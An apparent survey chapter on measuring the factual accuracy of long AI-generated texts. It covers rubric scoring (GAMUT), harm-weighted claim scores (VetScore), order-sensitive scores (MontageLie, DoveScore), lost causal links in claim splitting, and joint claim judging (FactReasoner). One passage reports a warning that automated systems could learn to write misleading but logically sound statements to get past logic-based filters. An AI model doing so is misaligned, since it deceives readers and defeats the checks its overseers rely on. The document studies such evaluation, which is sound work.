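Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many facts a list is missing. Suppose two people independently list facts about the bridge. The first finds 12, the second finds ten, and eight are on both lists, so the second person found two thirds of the first person's facts. If the second person also found two thirds of all the facts, there are about 15 in total, and the combined list of 14 is missing one. The estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same facts, as two models reading the same search results probably would.

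### GAMUT

A plain list of required facts doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test that allows for such questions. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it.

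Each question has a grading list, with 15 checks on average. For an open-ended set, one check might require the answer to name at least two of seven dishes, and further checks give extra credit for each dish named. Other checks cover single facts, lists that must be complete, relationships, and steps that must be in the right order. 98% of the 1,813 questions need more than single facts.

Each check has one of three levels of importance. The levels count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total score, so that an answer covering only the critical content roughly passes. With the average number of checks at each level, failing a critical check lowers the total by about ten points and failing a background check lowers it by about three.

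The scoring also penalizes a false statement more than an omission. If an answer meets *M* checks, partly meets *H*, misses *O* and contradicts *X*, its score for that level is

(*M* + 0.5*H* − 2*X*) / (*M* + *H* + *O* + 2*X*).

Suppose an answer meets five of six critical checks. If it leaves out the sixth, it scores 5/6, or 83%. If it gets the sixth wrong, it scores 3/7, or 43%. Guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has at least a 71% chance of being right, whereas F1@K can reward a guess with a 35% chance.

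The table shows results for five of the 14 models, in percent. The last column is the score when the question names the subject and there is no photograph.

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Score without photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
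| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 14 models. Every model missed far more checks than it contradicted. GPT-4o contradicted slightly fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored 24 points lower because it left out much more. Models left out some facts because they didn't recognize what was in the photograph, but even the best model scored only 73.7% when the question named the subject.

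Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the first drafts of the grading lists, using web searches. It then searched again for missing evidence, and a small team of annotators revised the lists twice. Chen and colleagues show that the choice of judge hardly matters, since Gemini and Claude ranked all 14 models identically, but the lists could still be biased. The facts Gemini included in its drafts may also be the ones it tends to mention in its answers, and annotators who start from a draft are more likely to correct errors in it than to notice missing facts.

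GAMUT can't replace a precision score, because the judge checks only the items on the grading list. Naming a dish outside the list of seven doesn't affect the score, so an answer could include an invented dish without losing points.

### One wrong dose among 40 claims

Errors differ in importance, as omissions do. If a treatment plan for a dog contains 39 true claims and one wrong drug dose, its precision is 39/40, or 97.5%. The plan would get the same score if the dose were right but the year of a cited study were wrong.

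VetScore, the program by Kartáč and colleagues for veterinary answers, weights each claim by the harm it could do. A language model rates every claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating ignores whether the claim is true and considers what would happen if it were false and a vet acted on it. With *w* for the rating and *v* equal to 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one,

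score = 1 − Σ *w*^2.426 (1 − *v*) / Σ *w*^2.426.

The researchers chose the exponent so that if a text had the same number of claims at each rating, the claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 1 has a weight of 1, and the weights for ratings 2 to 5 are about 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6. If the dose is rated 5 and the other 39 claims are rated 1, the plan with the wrong dose scores 39/88.6, or 44%. A plan with the correct dose but a wrong year scores 99%.

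Small changes in the ratings can change the score a lot. If the model rated the 39 harmless claims 2 instead of 1, the plan with the wrong dose would score 81%. If it rated the harmless claims 1 and the dose 4, the plan would score 57%. Even experts often differ by this much. Kartáč and colleagues had veterinary students, recent graduates and practicing vets rate the same claims, with three people rating each claim. Their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.62 on the easier question of whether a source supports a claim.

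The language models' ratings correlated with the experts' combined ratings at up to 0.76. The models gave a 4 more often than any other rating and rarely gave a 5, while the experts mostly gave ratings from 2 to 4. Removing the description of the five levels from the prompt lowered the correlation for Gemini 3.6 Flash from 0.73 to 0.66.

It's less clear that the weights improve the final score. Kartáč and colleagues applied the same formula to the experts' verdicts and ratings, and compared the result with VetScore's. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the correlation for individual passages was 0.76. Leaving out the harm ratings and simply counting supported claims gave 0.77. The vets didn't rate whole passages, so the study doesn't show whether the exponent matches their judgment of how dangerous a text is.

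The weights helped more with an alternative score that adds up the weights of the unsupported claims without dividing by the total. This score's correlation with the harm ratings was 0.74 when the weights were used and 0.67 when they weren't. A writer also can't offset a dangerous error in this score by adding trivial facts. Adding 100 harmless true claims to the treatment plan would raise its ordinary VetScore from 44% to 74%, but the sum would stay at 49.6.

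Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that VetScore doesn't address omissions. A treatment plan that gave no dose would lose no points for it, and one that left out a warning that the drug can kill dogs with kidney disease could still score 100%.

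## True claims, wrong connections: errors of order and argument

A text can include every important fact, get each one right and still give a false account by connecting them wrongly. A claim list doesn't record those connections. The table shows four short accounts of the Harrow Bridge. Suppose only the first is accurate.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Accurate | A ferry opened beside the Harrow Bridge. Traffic on the bridge fell by a third. The council then raised the toll. The ferry makes a profit. |
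| Wrong order | The council raised the toll on the Harrow Bridge. Traffic then fell by a third, and a ferry opened beside the bridge. The ferry makes a profit. |
| False cause | A ferry opened beside the Harrow Bridge. Traffic on the bridge fell by a third because the council raised the toll. The ferry makes a profit. |
| Bad argument | A ferry opened beside the Harrow Bridge. Traffic on the bridge fell by a third, so the ferry makes a profit. The council then raised the toll. |

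A splitter can get the same four claims from every version: a ferry opened beside the bridge, traffic fell by a third, the council raised the toll, and the ferry makes a profit. All four are true, so every version has a precision of 100%. But the wrong-order and false-cause versions attribute the fall in traffic to the higher toll, which came later. The bad-argument version correctly concludes that the ferry makes a profit, but infers this from the fall in traffic. That fact doesn't support the conclusion, since drivers may have switched to another road and even a busy ferry can lose money.

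### MontageLie

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from texts like the wrong-order version. They started with 1,303 pairs of a long source and an accurate summary. The sources are books and transcripts of television series, and average about 4,200 words. The summaries average about 260. They turned each summary into four false ones:

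1. GPT-4o-mini lists the events of the summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list until a chosen share of the pairs of events is in the wrong order.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time. Its instructions treat each event as happening after everything written so far. (When the researchers gave it the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the new order.)

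The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. Ten events form 45 pairs, and the "easy" level reverses 80% to 90% of them, or 36 to 40 pairs. The "extreme" level reverses only 5% to 15%, or three to six pairs, so the false story stays close to the true one.

In one example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Reordering these events makes it look as if Amy's outing with John provoked the violence. Two annotators checked the summaries made from 50 of the sources. At every level, at least 96% of the false summaries differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% left the events unchanged.

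### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues also designed a claim-level score that checks order. DoveScore splits a text into events and descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. It checks both kinds against the source. A language model then puts the correct events in order twice, once as they happened in the source and once as they happen in the text under evaluation. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs that the two sequences place differently. With α for the share of claims that are events,

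DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct).

In the bridge example, three of the four claims are events and the ferry's profit is a description, so α is 0.75. The accurate version scores 100%. The wrong-order version reverses all three pairs of events, so its order score is 0 and its DoveScore is 25%. The false-cause version implies that the toll rose before traffic fell, which reverses one of the three pairs, so it scores 75% if the model detects the implied order. The bad argument scores 100% because its events are in the right order. A false cause would also score 100% if the supposed cause came before the supposed effect.

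The table shows each evaluator's AUC-ROC on MontageLie, in percent. AUC-ROC is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 32B read the whole source and the whole summary. AlignScore checks one sentence at a time. FActScore and DoveScore both use GPT-4o-mini.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
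|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as its definition would suggest. DoveScore scores nearly 15 points higher than FActScore and almost 9 points higher than AlignScore, but only one point higher than the same model reading the whole text, and at the extreme level it does slightly worse than that model. One likely reason is that a few reversed pairs barely change the order score. If a summary has ten events and three to six reversed pairs, a perfect order check would lower its score by only 7% to 13%, and the fact checker's ordinary mistakes can easily outweigh that. DoveScore's main advantage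 over the whole-text judge is that an evaluator can see which events are wrong or out of place.

Zheng and colleagues call the step that orders the events critical and underexplored. It needs care because a story can tell events out of order. When the researchers rewrote the summaries with flashbacks and other changes in the telling, the evaluators' scores hardly changed, so judges can tolerate an unusual order of telling. The judges in this test were GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Newer models may do much better.

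### Why splitting loses the links

A splitter designed to produce the smallest checkable statements keeps what is on each side of a word like "because", "therefore" or "after" but drops the word itself. Some definitions of a claim make this almost unavoidable. VeriScore, for example, extracts descriptions of a single event or state, which excludes a causal link between two events.

Links between sentences are even easier to lose. A splitter that works sentence by sentence writes claims about the current sentence, even if it can see the ones around it. In the wrong-order version of the bridge story, the order of the sentences and the word "then" falsely suggest that the toll drove traffic away. Decontextualization doesn't recover this suggestion, because it fills in names and dates but not the relations between claims.

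Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, give the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have a smaller mass and rotate slightly slower, so both claims pass, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine how fast it rotates. They also collected 50 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in which the logic matters. SAFE missed the logical link in 60% of cases, VeriScore in 78% and FactCheck-GPT in 48%. They chose the statements for their logic, so these figures don't show how common such links are in ordinary text.

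In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary answers. They ran SAFE's splitter on two models' answers to 14 prompts that people had typed into chatbots, and four annotators examined the 451 resulting claims. On average, an answer was split into 24.5 claims, which left out 1.24 links of time, cause or condition. Of all the claims, 12.7% were incomplete, and half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewelry, but SAFE's claim included the drop without the condition.

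Leaving a condition out of a claim can change its label. When the annotators completed such claims by hand in a larger set of answers, 24.9% of them got a different label. Far fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the models look more accurate than they were.

### False premises, invalid steps and misleading truths

When a report argues for something, its conclusion depends on the links between its claims. Suppose the sea-wall report states that a flood like the one in 2011 costs the town $20 million and comes every ten years, and that a $60 million wall would last 50 years. The report recommends building the wall because, on these figures, it would prevent about five floods and save $100 million. But according to the official records, such floods come every 100 years. The wall would then prevent half a flood on average and save $10 million, a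 sixth of its cost.

If this is the only false claim among the 200, the report's precision is 199/200, or 99.5%, but its recommendation is no longer supported. A random sample of 50 claims would probably miss the mistake, and an evaluator who checks all 200 claims and finds it will still report 99.5%. The recommendation may not appear on the claim list, since it is advice.

This is a wrong premise, which a checker can find by taking claims one at a time. An *invalid step* is harder to find because every premise is true. For example, a report might say, "The next town's wall held in the 2015 storm, so a wall here would stop a flood like the one in 2011." The wall did hold, but the 2015 storm was far weaker. A good splitter skips the second half of the sentence because it is a prediction, so the list contains one true claim and leaves out the argument.

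A statement can also mislead without any invalid step. "No house behind the next town's wall has flooded since the town finished building it" could be true because the town finished the wall only last summer. Readers infer that the wall works, but this isn't stated, so a checker that tests both the claims and the stated links between them would find nothing wrong.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that adding a second test to a logic check doesn't solve this. Suppose that, according to the evidence, the US Federal Reserve might raise interest rates by 0.5%. Most people would accept that it also might not, although this doesn't follow in strict logic. A system that requires claims to pass both tests would reject this reasonable inference, while one that rejects only claims that fail both would let through every misleading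 statement that is logically sound. The paper also warns that automated systems could learn to write such statements to get past logic-based filters.

The second test could still be useful if an evaluator reported its result separately, as a warning for a person to look into. The objection is strongest against programs that have to accept or reject a claim without human review.

### Writing the links out as claims

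The most direct fix is to add the lost links to the claim list, for example by changing the splitter's instructions. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and attribution, before it writes any claims.

VeriFact instead repairs SAFE's list of claims afterwards. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and VeriFact acts on anything at least one model flags. Together the models found 85% of the missing links that people had marked. A model then fills in the incomplete claims and writes a new claim for each missing link. On a set of answers chosen because SAFE's claims had many of these faults, missing links fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer.

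That leaves more than half of them missing, and the true result may be worse, because GPT-4o counted the missing links with the same prompt it had used to help VeriFact find them. A link that GPT-4o tends to overlook would escape both the repair and the count. Another splitter, VERIFY, missed only 0.51 links per answer because it writes fewer and longer claims. Keeping claims long is thus an easy way to preserve links, but it makes it harder to tell which part of a claim is wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that VeriFact needs too many model calls for real-time use.

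Xie and colleagues check the links between facts separately from the facts themselves. Their system keeps sentences whole and uses GPT-4o to decide whether a sentence states a cause, a condition, a sequence in time or a concession ("although"). If it does, the system searches for evidence about that relation, and five language models vote on whether it holds. The sentence's score is a weighted average of this verdict and the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The Mars sentence scores 1 for its facts and 0 for its logic, or 0.5 overall.

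This requires an extra search and five extra verdicts for every sentence that states a link. The system also assigns each sentence only one main type of relation, and it can miss an argument that runs over several sentences. The wrong-order bridge story would probably pass, because no sentence in it states that the toll caused anything.

A causal link listed as a claim needs evidence for the link itself, because a source can confirm both events without confirming that one caused the other. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2026) extract pairs of events and the relation between them from both the claim and the evidence. The evidence logically supports the claim only if the events match, directly or through a chain of events, and the relation is the same. Many sources report events without saying what caused them, so this strict rule probably rejects some true causal claims for lack of evidence.

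Adding one false link to 200 true claims also lowers precision by just half a percentage point, so a reader who sees only the score is unlikely to notice the error.

### Judging claims together

FActScore and most later systems judge each claim separately, using only the passages retrieved for it. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) judges all the claims together. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim. A probability model then combines these estimates, starting every claim with a 50% chance of being true and every passage with a 99% chance. A claim counts as supported if its final probability is above 50%.

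One of their examples has a claim that one passage supports with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts with a strength of 0.9. The model weighs the two possibilities, allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong:

- If the claim is true: 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.086
- If the claim is false: (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.185

The probability that the claim is true is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.185), or 32%. If a new passage contradicts the opposing one, the probability rises to 59% and the claim passes.

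The table shows results for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study, with Llama 3.1 70B making the judgments. The last column gives the average difference, in points, between a biography's score and its human score.

| Method | Average precision | Average error per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 62% | |
| VeriScore's prompt | 38% | 27 |
| FActScore's prompt | 59% | 16 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 42% | 23 |
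| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 60% | 11 |
| FactReasoner, with links between passages too | 60% | 11 |

The gain comes from checking every claim against every passage, since a passage retrieved for one claim often shows whether another is true. Linking the passages to each other brought no further gain here, which Marinescu and colleagues attribute to most linked passages agreeing.

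They also tested 1,000 true claims, each with one supporting passage and one contradicting passage. With Llama, FactReasoner accepted 88% when it did not link the passages, compared with 35% for FActScore's prompt and 6% for VeriScore's. All the claims were true, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The test shows that FactReasoner rejects fewer true claims than the two prompts when the evidence conflicts, but not that it can spot false ones.

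FactReasoner doesn't solve the problem of lost connections, because its model links claims to passages and passages to each other, but not claims to each other. It would give all four claims in the bridge example a high probability in every version. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' coherence filter links claims to the claims they depend on, but its graphs made no sense for biographies.

The method also needs many more prompts than a checker that judges each claim once, which would use 200 prompts for 200 claims. With five passages for each claim, there could be up to 1,000 different passages, so comparing every claim with every passage would take 200,000 prompts. Comparing the passages with each other would add a million.

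Judging every pair of claims for order or cause would take many checks, since 200 claims form 19,900 pairs. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues had DoveScore sort all the events in one step, and they accept that this may be less accurate than comparing events in pairs.

### Judging the text as a whole

Besides checking the claims, an evaluator could have a model read the whole text and judge its order and argument. This takes only one long prompt per text, and on MontageLie it was much better than checking claims alone, but its AUC-ROC of 64% is still too weak to rely on. The verdict also doesn't show where the error is. The judge needs the evidence as well as the text, and while MontageLie supplies one source that contains the whole story, a research report may draw on dozens of documents that don't fit in one prompt.

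A narrower approach examines only the argument for the main conclusion. The evaluator lists the conclusion's premises, checks every one, and then asks whether each step of the argument follows. For the sea-wall report, this would catch both the wrong flood frequency and the comparison with the weaker storm. It would miss a true but misleading claim unless the evaluator also asks what a reader is likely to conclude and whether the evidence supports that.

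*Mr.LHDR* (2026), a test of AI research agents with 102 tasks, scores answers in a similar way. Each task has a checklist of intermediate conclusions and a verified graph of how they depend on each other. The plain checklist score is the average share of conclusions that the answer states correctly. The main reasoning score also uses the graph, so the credit for a conclusion depends on the conclusions beneath it. A stricter measure counts an answer only if the final result and every necessary conclusion are right. An answer that reached the right result but got one of five necessary conclusions wrong would score 80% on the checklist and zero on the strict measure. But someone has to prepare a graph for every task, which is practical for a fixed test but not for reports on new questions.

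### Evidence beyond stories

MontageLie contains only plots, in which order matters more than it does in most reports, and a language model wrote all the lies. Some evidence comes from other kinds of text, such as the answers to general chatbot prompts in the VeriFact study. *Face4RAG* (2024) studied answers in Chinese that models wrote from retrieved documents, and found that logical fallacies made up a considerable share of the factual errors in real use. It therefore introduced a splitter that keeps the logical connections in an answer.

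The largest collection, Xie and colleagues' dataset, has 1,080 texts on 36 topics in engineering, the humanities, and the natural and social sciences. Annotators judged 5,706 statements that assert a logical link. Of these, 3,358 concern causes and 473 concern time, so a check on order alone would miss most of the links in such texts.

Annotators found 78% of the statements false, but this rate reflects the design, in which GPT-4o wrote the texts with instructions to plant at least two logical errors in each. Some planted errors also contain a false claim, which an ordinary claim-level check could catch. The dataset is therefore useful for testing whether a checker notices bad logic, but not for estimating how often real reports contain it. *SynClaimEval* (2025) makes test claims in a similar way, by corrupting a document's argument, for example by swapping cause and effect.

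In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on applying formal logic and verification to fact-checking and related problems. They found no accepted criterion for when splitting a text into claims preserves its truth. They propose stating one in natural logic, a system for reasoning directly over sentences, and testing existing splitters against it. They note that a split could meet such a criterion and still lose what readers would infer from the original text.
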